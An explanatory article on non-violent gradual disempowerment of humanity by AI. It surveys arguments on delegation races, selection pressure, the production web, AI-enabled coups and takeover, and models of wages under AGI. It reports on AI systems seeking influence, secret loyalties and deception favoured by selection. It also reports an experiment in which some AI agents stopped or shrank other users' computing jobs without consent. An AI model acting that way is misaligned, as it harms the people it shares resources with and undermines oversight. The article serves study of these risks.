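# Non-violent mechanisms of gradual human disempowerment by AI

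## What it means to lose control without a conflict

Gradual disempowerment is a slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, with no sudden seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argued that people could lose this influence without any AI system rebelling, because machines come to outperform them in the roles that institutions have always needed people to fill. The idea reached a general audience in October 2026 through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

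Suppose a country elects a government that has promised to stop data centres from spreading over farmland. No official still knows the land-use code well enough to write the bill, so AI systems draft it. Other AI systems predict that a strict version would drive investment abroad, and parliament passes a mild one. Many voters own shares in the data-centre firms through their pensions, but when a board overrules its AI planners, the share price drops and the board backs down. A boycott achieves nothing because households now account for a small part of the firms' sales. The data centres keep spreading, even though people in this country live comfortably and still vote, own property and shop.

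The country is imaginary, but its parts come from the literature. Kulveit and colleagues describe states where citizens still vote but neither they nor their politicians control the important decisions. The board example comes from *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

### The terms

The voters in this country have explicit control, meaning deliberate ways to steer an institution, such as voting, striking, boycotting or suing. But they have lost leverage, the ability to get something from an institution because it needs their work, taxes, service or consent. Where most people have leverage, institutions tend to serve them even when nobody is steering, because an institution that cannot run without people has to keep them alive, trained and reasonably willing. This tendency is called implicit alignment. For example, a government that needs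 skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to pay for schools whether or not anyone campaigns for them.

The minister keeps the legal right to decide (formal control) but has lost most of the practical ability to change the outcome (effective control). *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives two examples of this gap. Investors "own" shares and try to use the profits to affect the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Military leaders give an order one day and find that nothing happens.

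Displacement and delegation create the gap. Displacement occurs when AI replaces people in a role that gave them income or influence, as with the officials who used to write bills. Delegation occurs when people hand a decision to an AI system, whether or not a human can overrule it.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of influence over outcomes shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each could look in the economy. In the milder case, output grows rapidly and people live on capital income or state payments, while more and more economic activity serves the operations of AI systems. In the severe case, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though the country looks rich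 in economic statistics.

### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues apply the term "alignment" to whole societies as well as to AI systems. They call a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies people's individual or collective preferences, and they leave aside whether the system is just. Their argument has five premises.

1. Economies, governments and similar systems broadly produce what people want, though nothing in their nature guarantees it. This is an empirical claim.
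2. Two things keep them that way: explicit control, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought. This is also empirical, but hard to test, because no society has ever run without human work.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both supports weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want. This is conditional on AI that can replace people.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. That such rewards exist is empirical. The rest is conditional on capable AI, though not on AI that can fill nearly every role.
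5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others, as when a rich industry obtains favourable laws. The links are empirical; how far damage would travel along them in an automated society is conditional.
6. Therefore, if several systems drift together and far enough, people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe. The conclusion is conditional on AI that can replace people in nearly every role.

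The argument depends heavily on that last condition, that machines become more competitive than people in almost all societal functions, including decision-making, art and companionship. It appears in the paper's summary but not as a numbered claim. The third claim is a matter of degree. If AI doesn't replace people in some important roles, people keep leverage there, and the argument implies a partial loss of control instead of a total one.

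The first premise is modest. 80,000 Hours supports it with the long growth of population, wealth and life expectancy, while acknowledging wars and pollution. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge worse harms, including genocide, but point out that even the most abhorrent regimes needed people to run them, which limited how badly they could fail the population before they collapsed.

The third claim is the most open to challenge. It is close to true by definition that implicit alignment weakens when an institution stops needing people. The claim that explicit control also weakens needs a further argument, which is stronger for some forms of control than for others. A strike works only because the employer needs the strikers, so it stops working when that need ends. A vote works because officials respect the count, and they might keep respecting it out of law or habit long after the government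 has stopped relying on taxes from voters' wages. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a government that no longer depends on its citizens loses less by rolling back their rights. States funded by oil revenue are the nearest existing test of this argument.

None of the six claims requires an AI system to disobey anyone. AI alignment, in the usual technical sense, is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers or users want, and the drift could occur even if every system met that standard. Each firm automates to keep up with its competitors and each ministry to save money, but nobody has chosen the combined result. So making AI systems obey their developers would not be enough to prevent it. 80,000 Hours notes the natural reply that people with obedient systems could use them to foresee the problem and solve it. It is plausible that they could foresee it, but solving it would still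 require a firm or a state to make a sacrifice that its rivals might refuse to make.

In July 2025, the same six researchers published a version of the argument, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

### Earlier versions of the idea

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the economic logic more than twenty years earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper contrasts "bangs", in which intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster, with "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation arises but then gradually and irrevocably evolves until almost nothing of value remains. Bostrom argued that this could happen through selection. Machine intelligences can copy themselves almost instantly, so competition among them would run far faster than biological evolution. Agents that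 spend part of their resources on "hobbies", things worth doing but not productive, would be outcompeted by agents that do not.

Bostrom also distinguished two ways to lose this competition. The hobbyists may keep what they have while their share of all resources shrinks, or their holdings may fall until they die out. This is an early form of the distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. He thought the outcome depended on property rights, and that near-perfect enforcement would limit the hobbyists' loss to a shrinking share. His remedy was to tilt the competition in their favour, for instance by taxing the non-hobbyists, but he recognised that a society that declined to subsidise its hobbyists would eventually outcompete the societies that did.

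Christiano set his scenario in ordinary companies and agencies rather than a posthuman future. In his account, machine learning is good at pursuing goals that can be measured over a short period, such as reducing reported crimes, and much worse at pursuing the goals behind them, such as preventing crime. As institutions hand more work to such systems, the measured goals and the real ones diverge. People get richer for a while, reformers lack a clear target, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the second half of the essay, AI systems that seek influence for themselves cause a sudden breakdown, and Christiano expected the two problems to interact.

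*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts society-wide harms from AI into six types by who is accountable. One type, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm from technology for which no single group is accountable. Its real example is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. The paper also describes a fictional "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and end up needing no human workers or customers.

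Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, disputed the assumption that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event, a view she quotes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kulveit and colleagues cite her as a forerunner, but their scenario requires neither a trigger nor a collapse. Society may still be functioning at the end, and functioning well by the usual measures, so someone who watches only for fragility could miss the loss of control.

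### Takeovers, coups and the threat of force

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the word "takeover" for AI systems that actively seize power. The usual argument for expecting a takeover is that AI systems may have goals their developers did not intend, and that money and control help with almost any goal. A takeover therefore requires a failure of AI alignment, in which the systems act against the wishes of their developers and users. Bales distinguishes this from a world that AI use has made so complex that people can no longer understand or shape it. This second possibility is much closer to gradual disempowerment.

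He also distinguishes three meanings of "disempowered". Under domination, someone or something holds illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people cannot build decent lives. Under disenfranchisement, humanity has lost its influence over the direction of civilisation. Relative disempowerment is roughly partial disenfranchisement in a population that can still live well, while absolute disempowerment involves incapacitation.

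In a coup, the danger comes from AI that obeys only a few people. *AI-enabled coups*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely plotters. An AI workforce could be loyal to them alone, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group could have exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment may have no date and no winner, since company owners and ministers can lose effective control along with everyone else.

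The three scenarios can still lead to one another. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, which Kulveit and colleagues count among the things that tie governments to their populations. A state that replaces them with machines just to save money also removes an obstacle to a coup.

Disempowerment is "non-violent" here if no war, revolt or coup causes it. Force, or the threat of it, may still play a part. A government may automate its army and its economy because it fears a rival that has already done so. Citizens may stop protesting because the police can predict and break up any protest, in which case we can infer very little from the absence of protest. Domination, as Bales defines it, requires only the ability to compel people, whether or not anyone uses it. The outcome can also be violent. In the worst versions of Critch and Russell's story, people go to war with the automated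 companies or die before they can organise a defence.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects movements and counter-movements along the way, and possibly major social conflict, which the expectation of very advanced AI could set off before the technology arrives. This is a good objection to the scenario as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they say more about why protest would lose its force than about who would protest, when, and with which allies. The objection is weaker against the mechanism, because early and angry opposition might save people's leverage while they still have some, or it might fail, and neither outcome would refute the premise that replaceable people have less leverage.

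### When the loss would be permanent

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Gradual disempowerment can meet the second condition even if nobody dies, but claiming that it does requires strong evidence that the loss of potential would be permanent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) gives the fullest account of that burden. It is a failure-mode analysis, which traces the paths to a disaster and identifies the barriers that would have to fail on each. It sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: humanity must have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, and it must have permanently lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. Delegation, dependence on AI and temporary interruptions of human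 control do not meet this test.

Two quantities distinguish losing influence from losing the ability to recover it. *H* represents how much effective influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Q* is the probability that people keep or regain their influence under a specified hazardous process. Neither is a calibrated measure, but the distinction is useful. An occupied country can have a low *H* and a high *Q* if its people have little say now but are likely to be liberated. The worrying case for gradual disempowerment is the reverse, in which people still have a fair amount of influence but the means of recovering it if they lose it are disappearing.

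The same paper shows how easily a risk estimate can miss this outcome. Let *E* be an existential outcome and *C* a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI. Then

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* and not *C*).

Gradual disempowerment can occur without any such catastrophe, so it belongs in the last term. An analyst who counts only the paths that involve a disaster implicitly assumes that term is zero.

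The country with the data centres is dependent but can recover if the ministry can switch off its drafting systems and train officials to do the work again, within some years and at a bearable cost. The loss begins to look permanent if nobody is left who could check the training, if rival states would overtake a country that paused, and if the government needs nothing that its voters could withhold. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" for similar reasons, because the mechanisms people would use to correct course have themselves decayed. Their argument rests on reasoning about how control would be lost and has no complete precedent, since every past society still needed people for something.

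On some views, even a permanent loss of control would not be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours notes that some versions might resemble a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management, and that humanity might one day choose to hand the future to successors it thinks worthy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people live well, humanity has lost an enormous part of its potential if it can no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. If Bostrom's hobbyists kept their property while their share of the whole shrank, he would count the outcome as a whimper only if the lost potential were great enough.

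## Why competition pushes decisions from people to AI

In Bostrom's scenario, hobbyists fall behind because their rivals spend nothing on hobbies. Competition plays much the same role in later accounts of gradual disempowerment. In these accounts, people can stop being involved in decisions even if nobody wants to remove them, because organisations that keep people involved do worse than those that don't.

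### From advice to autonomy

A wholesaler might buy an AI system to help set its prices. At first, a manager sets them using the system's recommendations. These are good, so she lets the system set prices subject to her approval, and soon it proposes 6,000 changes a day. A careful check takes eight minutes, so one person can do 60 in a working day. The firm can hire 100 reviewers, have one reviewer spend about five seconds on each change, or stop requiring approval. A competitor that no longer requires approval changes its prices within a minute and pays no reviewers, so the wholesaler has to do the same or lose customers.

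At five seconds per change, the manager still has formal control because the approval step remains, but she has lost most of her effective control. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi make a similar argument in an August 2026 position paper. They argue that repeated requests for approval may make people pay less attention, and that prolonged automation may erode the skills needed to supervise, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026).

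*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how a firm could gradually loosen its control over an AI system. Overseers check the system's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the firm drops the checks to save money. Its instructions also become vaguer. For example, after a year of giving the system detailed briefs for advertisements, the firm just tells it to produce a new campaign, and gives it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire so that it can carry out its plans.

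Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make better decisions about investments and suppliers as well as faster ones, which adds to the pressure on firms to use them. They also point out that a human expert needs years of training and cannot be duplicated, while a firm can run another copy of a trained system for the price of the compute.

Regulation widens the cost difference. Employers have to observe minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions. Several governments now regulate AI developers, so AI no longer operates in the "regulatory vacuum" that Kulveit and colleagues described, but a firm still pays no social security contributions on a software subscription.

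The last pressure begins before AI can do the work. A firm that expects to automate a job in five years has less reason to train people for it now, and young people have less reason to learn it. By the time AI can do the job, fewer people can, so automation looks more necessary than it otherwise would. Less training also weakens oversight, because checking AI's work can require experience that people usually get in junior jobs. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, found that at a pharmaceutical company that used AI to draft drug-approval documents, only an experienced person could judge whether a draft was right.

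Hiring offers some weak evidence of this. Armstrong and Shah link AI tools to slower hiring of junior software engineers, but cannot say whether firms were reacting to what the tools did or to what firms expected the tools to do. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for entry-level jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Nearly half of the 16% decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his co-authors think rising interest rates and cuts at large technology companies are more likely causes.

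### Why each firm gains and all of them lose

Suppose ten firms each decide whether to delegate their main decisions to AI. A firm that delegates gains 3, but every firm, including that one, loses 1 for each delegation, perhaps because customers have less to spend or the industry's pool of skilled people shrinks.

| Other firms that delegate | Result if this firm keeps people deciding | Result if it delegates |
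|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

Whatever the others do, a firm is better off by 2 if it delegates. So all ten delegate, and each ends up at −7, when each would have had 0 if none had delegated. In general, if delegating earns a firm *g* and costs each of the *n* firms *c*, a firm will delegate when *g* is greater than *c*, and all of them end up worse off when *nc* is greater than *g*. With these numbers, that happens when there are at least four firms.

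All the firms would gain from an agreement not to delegate, but each would also gain from breaking it. A partial agreement has the same weakness. If four firms hold back while six delegate, the four get −6 and the six get −3. The four do better than the −7 they would get if all ten delegated, but they fall behind their rivals.

The outcome depends on how large the shared cost is and who bears it. Nobody has measured this cost for delegation to AI. If it is small, the race makes everyone richer. If it falls on people outside the ten firms, such as workers or citizens, each firm ends with a payoff of 3 and none has a reason to want an agreement.

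Those people could organise on their own behalf, but they face a similar problem. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a movement that tries to restrict AI to uses that assist people. Joining forces costs each member *c* now and raises the movement's chance of winning from *q*₀ to *q*₁. Victory is worth *b* in every later period, and members discount the future at a rate *r*. In this model unity pays only if

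(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *b* / (*e*^*r* − 1) > *c*.

People whose jobs are safe for now may underestimate what they stand to lose, or may think the cause is hopeless. Either way, they leave the first victims to fight alone. Park and Tegmark give the example of digital artists, many of whom dismissed image generators as overhyped in 2022 and lost income to them a year later. Their model explains why a movement might fail to unite, but they call the historical examples that support it preliminary.

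### The production web

The ten firms compete but do not trade with one another, whereas the automated companies in Critch and Russell's fictional "production web" do both. In the story, software companies sell "management assistants" that read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Another version does software engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years machines can do almost any job more cheaply than people. Living standards rise, and most workers who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Some companies keep employing people on principle, but they fail because they cannot match their automated competitors' prices.

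Critch and Russell distinguish two pressures to automate. Automation speeds up a firm's own work, and automated firms prefer to deal with one another because their deals close faster. The second pressure penalises a firm for employing people even if those people do excellent work, because its partners don't want to wait for them. Eventually automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight, together with robotic factories, can supply each other with everything they need. They then have no commercial reason to protect human well-being, so they lose the implicit alignment described earlier.

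The trading loop alone does not explain why the owners lose control, because the companies still have boards that could in principle order them to change course. In Critch and Russell's explanation, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating business leaders, and nobody can read these goals in the software or audit the results. By the time the boards are sure that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs. The story shows how competition could spread through an economy AI systems whose goals differ slightly from their owners', but not that owners would also lose control of perfectly obedient systems.

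### The selection argument

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues more generally that natural selection applies to AI. Natural selection needs three conditions, none specific to biology: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because companies use different systems, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever works.

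Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population. If copies are exact, it reduces to

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies each individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose that half of all AI systems in business act without human approval, and that these leave three copies for every two left by the rest. After one round their share is 60%, and after ten it is about 98%. No manager has to be persuaded that approval is a bad idea. The firms that require it just make up less and less of the economy.

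Hendrycks concludes that selection will favour "selfish" AI systems, meaning systems that spread at people's expense, whatever their intentions. He compares an AI agent told not to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options and will do better whenever it could gain from an undetected crime. But his definition of selfishness is very broad. It often covers a system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word even to systems that help people build more capable but less interpretable AI. Under such a broad definition, his conclusion adds little to the argument about the delegation race. The claim that selection will favour deceptive and power-seeking systems is much stronger, and it requires that deception and power-seeking help a system to spread.

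In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich object that this kind of evolution looks more like domestication. They argue that people choose with foresight which systems to copy and may choose docile, obedient ones, as animal breeders did, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish machines. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry treat the question as one of degree. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in an open environment. They want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be centralised and complete, according to a notice from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

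Boudry and Friederich's objection works well against the prediction that machines will betray their owners. It is weaker against gradual disempowerment, because a domesticated animal serves its owner, and a firm under competitive pressure will select AI systems that obey it and make money, whatever that does to everyone else. There is some experimental evidence that effectiveness and ethics can conflict. Anthropic researchers simulated a consultancy and a software team staffed by AI agents, and found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's, so a client who judged only by results would have chosen the teams.

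States also compete. MacInnes and colleagues (2024) argue that this rivalry forces states to adopt effective practices even when they harm people, because a state that refuses risks defeat by one that adopts them. This pressure could be harder to escape than market competition, since no higher authority can enforce an agreement between states. But conquest is rarer than it once was, so today the pressure would have to come mainly from the fear of falling behind.

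### How far the race has gone

Share trading is the clearest case of a market where speed has already removed people from individual decisions. Nobody can approve each order from a fast trading algorithm, because the price would move before they had read the order. People were still able to reverse the 2010 flash crash. They can therefore lose control of individual decisions and keep control of the market, at least where they can halt it and undo what happened, though a year of automated hiring is much harder to undo.

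Most companies are far from this point. For Armstrong and Shah's April 2026 study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers at more than twenty companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and property. They found that workers were doing less work by hand and supervising AI tools more. People stayed "in the loop" for most tasks, and the companies made no significant layoffs because of AI. The researchers saw even AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, as an incremental advance on older office software.

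The study also found a commercial reason to limit delegation. One technology company used a language model to sort customers' questions but had older software send fixed replies, because the company could not predict what the model would say. Competition rewards reliability as well as speed, and while AI systems remain unpredictable, delegating to them for speed can reduce reliability.

The study covered large, established firms in the first three years of using the technology. Armstrong and Shah point out that such companies change slowly, and that the real transformation might come from new competitors organised in a completely different way. The delegation race would be expected to work through such competitors, so the study is only weak evidence against it. The study does show that managers still had a good deal of choice.

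One reason may be that delegating to AI had not yet brought companies much benefit. Columbia SIPA (2026) cites a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in which companies reported that AI had raised their productivity by only 1.8% in 2025. It adds that many companies, particularly those with highly regulated or unionised workplaces, had invested in AI without changing how they operate. AI has improved a lot since 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to the pressure firms will face later. The point about unions and regulation may stay relevant for longer, because it suggests that people can use bargaining power and the law to slow delegation while they still have them.

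AI agents that each serve their own user can produce worse results for the group than a single agent serving everyone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios where several people's requests compete for a shared resource. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value with the model Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5, while teams of agents that could message each other achieved 30% and 12%. The single agent also did better in the other three settings, which involved a fully booked clinic, group orders and bookings, and a queue of software changes before a release.

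Much of the gap came from inaction. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Other behaviour looked more like rivalry, with agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it, so pressure for good results may not eliminate the behaviour.

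Some of these failures were easy to fix. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. The experiment tested coordination, not market competition, because agents that lost did not go out of business. It supports the limited claim that a group can do badly even when each agent is working for its own user. A hospital can give all its agents the same instructions, but in a market of rival firms, someone would first have to gain the power to instruct every firm's agents.

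### Does the scenario need misaligned AI?

The AI researcher Tom Davidson makes the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He argues that the convincing versions of the scenario depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. On this view, if AI systems serve people's interests, handing decisions to them could be very good, and keeping them out could be a serious mistake. This is because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and better decision-makers might give them more effective control over what happens.

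Davidson grants that most people could lose out as their labour loses its value, but he doubts that everyone would. With truthful AI advisers, the few dozen leaders of powerful states and AI companies would know what was coming, and it would be in their interest to prevent it. He guesses that universal disempowerment, even though the technical problem of alignment has been solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

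The ten firms show what is right and what is missing in this. Each firm's AI may do exactly what the firm wants, and all ten still end at −7. A truthful adviser would predict that result and, if the firm had only this one decision to make, would still recommend delegating. But Davidson expects the leaders to face the same decision many times, which changes the calculation. Suppose the firms agree to hold back, and all of them delegate for good if one breaks the agreement. A cheat gains 2 once and then loses 7 in every later round. If a firm values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, cheating fails to pay when

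2 − 7*d* / (1 − *d*) < 0,

that is, when *d* is greater than 2/9. Even quite impatient firms would keep their word.

That result assumes that firms can see who has delegated and that cheating does not give a firm a lasting lead. If one round of delegation is enough to take over the market, the threat of punishment will not deter firms. A firm that has dismissed its experts may also be unable to return to human decision-making. Having few leaders and good advice therefore makes cooperation more likely but does not guarantee it.

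Kulveit replied under Davidson's notes that much of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. He thinks the scenario holds if an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that it does not hold if "aligned" means that AI carries out the considered wishes of all humanity, but that is far more than developers usually mean.

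Kulveit also expects a company's AI to serve the company rather than the person who nominally runs it. If a chief executive wants to slow automation and this would hurt profits, a system aligned with the company will argue against her, and the shareholders may well agree with it. Governments face a similar choice. AI that serves the state could reduce officials to approving its decisions as a formality, while AI that serves a president could make him a dictator. Davidson asked why the people in charge would not anticipate this and change the system's goals. Some could, but a chief executive who puts her own judgement above profits can already lose her job. Kulveit's argument is therefore strongest for leaders who must answer to investors or keep up with rivals. It is weaker for a ruler or monopolist with no one to fear, where Davidson's prediction of concentrated power looks more likely.

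David Krueger, another of the paper's six authors, answered that leaders might give up control knowingly. Someone could accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases with what they owned. Each person who takes such a deal pressures others to do the same, because they need power now to have any later. Davidson thought this scenario involved misaligned AI, since the person could have chosen a system that would keep representing them. Krueger disagreed, saying that people may simply have to choose between short-term power and long-term control.

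His deeper worry is that developers might know how to make AI that serves people well but find that it performs much worse than the alternative, in which case competition would stop them from using it. The AI they used instead would be misaligned, as Davidson's objection requires, but solving the technical problem would not have helped. Davidson agrees that competition makes misalignment much harder to handle, and he finds one version of this worry coherent, in which AI systems do not seek power but still fail to serve people well. The two sides disagree more about how hard it would be for a small number of leaders to stop.

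Most people own little and run nothing, so they lose leverage under either outcome. But if a few people keep effective control, they can still change course, and others can try to persuade them or remove them from office. If competition has left even the leaders unable to change the outcome, replacing them won't change it either.

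## What happens to wages when machines can do all work

People who own little get most of their leverage from their work. If machines could do every job, this leverage would depend on how much human work was still worth. Economists' models of that situation disagree less than they first appear to.

### Why automation has usually raised wages

Suppose a baker spends half her day mixing dough and the other half shaping and baking it, and makes 100 loaves. Then the bakery buys a mixing machine. She can now shape and bake all day, so the bakery makes 200 loaves, and it still can't make any without her. Her time is worth more because the machine has made mixing cheap. Economists call the baker and the machine complements, because having more of one raises the value of the other.

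Some bakers may still lose their jobs if customers don't want twice as much bread, because the bakery then needs fewer people. Over the past two centuries, most workers who lost jobs this way could eventually find other work, because machines did only some of the tasks in the economy and people were scarce for the rest.

Now suppose a second machine can shape and bake 200 loaves a day at a cost of $40. The baker is as skilled as before, but the machine is now a substitute for her, so no bakery will pay her more than $40 a day. If the machine's cost falls to $10, so does the most she can earn at a bakery. In the past, she could have moved to a job that machines couldn't do. If machines can do every job, their cost will limit her pay in any job she takes.

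### Restrepo's model

The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out what happens when every kind of work has such a ceiling. He assumes that the economy has developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of useful work. People, compute or both can do each kind of work, and the amount done is

*X* = *L* + *Q* / *α*,

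where *L* is the human labour used, *Q* is the compute used, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. If it takes 50 units of compute to replace an hour of translation, 500 units replace ten hours.

The model assumes that *α* is finite for all work, though it may be very large, and that the economy's total compute grows without limit. Physical work meets the first condition if computers can control the necessary machinery. Restrepo argues that even therapy may meet it, because an always-available AI system with the skill of the world's best therapists could make up for the missing human touch.

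Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot grow indefinitely unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, does too. His examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and keeping order. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while both the amount and the value stay within limits. This may be true of crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and academic economics, though he says the boundary will depend on what future people want.

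In the long run, AI does all kinds of bottleneck work. If only people repaired power lines, the number of repairs would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and the price of a repair would rise until it was worth using compute instead. People might still repair lines alongside AI systems. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, because its price never rises enough to justify the compute.

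In his slides for the paper, Restrepo argues that comparative advantage would not protect people's wages from competition with AI. Comparative advantage is the principle that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. By the same reasoning, AI could make bread while people made wine. In his view, however, the supply of AI bread would keep growing while the supply of human wine could not, and an economy with plenty of bread and very little wine would do better to have AI make both. People could still make wine, but they could not charge more for it than AI-made wine cost.

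Once AI does every kind of bottleneck work, people and compute simply add up. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is now the economy's total compute, *H* is all human work measured by the compute that would replace it, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Suppose it would take 500 units of compute to replace an accountant for a month, and each unit could produce $6 of output elsewhere. Hiring her frees compute worth $3,000. No employer will pay her more than that, because compute would be cheaper, and if employers compete for her, they won't be able to pay her much less. People whose supplementary work remains entirely human earn less than the compute that would replace them costs, which is why nobody has automated their jobs.

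The labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work, is therefore *H* / (*Q* + *H*). The table assumes that all human work is worth 1 unit of compute and that each unit of compute produces 1 unit of output.

| Compute in the economy | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Wages are the same in every row, but the labour share tends to zero because all the growth goes to the owners of compute. The last column also shows the share of output that the economy would lose in a general strike, which falls from half in the first row to only 1% in the last. Workers can therefore lose nearly all their leverage without taking a pay cut. Restrepo similarly concludes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in an AGI economy "we would not be missed".

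The model doesn't predict how soon this would happen. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, 10²¹ for all the computers in today's economy, and 10⁵⁴ for what might be possible in the very long run. Today's computers therefore match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so people still provide nearly all of the world's combined computing power. If computers reached 10⁵⁴, people's share would be negligible. The comparison is rough, because an AI system may need much more or much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

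Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Suppose a representative 1% of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to. If they produced more there than they had added to the AI economy, total output would rise, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved. So average wages with AGI cannot be lower than before.

Individual workers can still lose out. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, workers move out of automated tasks slowly and wages change smoothly. If AI's limited abilities hold it back instead, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and pay can drop suddenly while people whose work AI cannot yet do earn a large premium. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this premium to the pay of construction workers on US data-centre projects, who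 earn an average of about $81,800 a year, roughly 32% more than those on other projects.

### Why wages might rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a gloomier conclusion from similar assumptions. In their model, production requires every task, and firms automate the simplest tasks first. Automation initially raises wages, but it also pushes workers into fewer and fewer tasks. Eventually those tasks can't usefully employ everyone, and some people have to compete with machines for automated work. They can earn only what it would cost to have a machine do that work, and wages everywhere fall to the same level because any employer can hire them.

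Wages fall to the machine's level before machines can do all work. If the economy has *k* units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens when firms have automated a fraction *k* / (1 + *k*) of all tasks. That is half of all tasks when capital and labour are equal, and about 91% when there is ten times as much capital as labour. In one example with the latter ratio, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, which could mean decades of raises for a worker, and then drop by about 85%.

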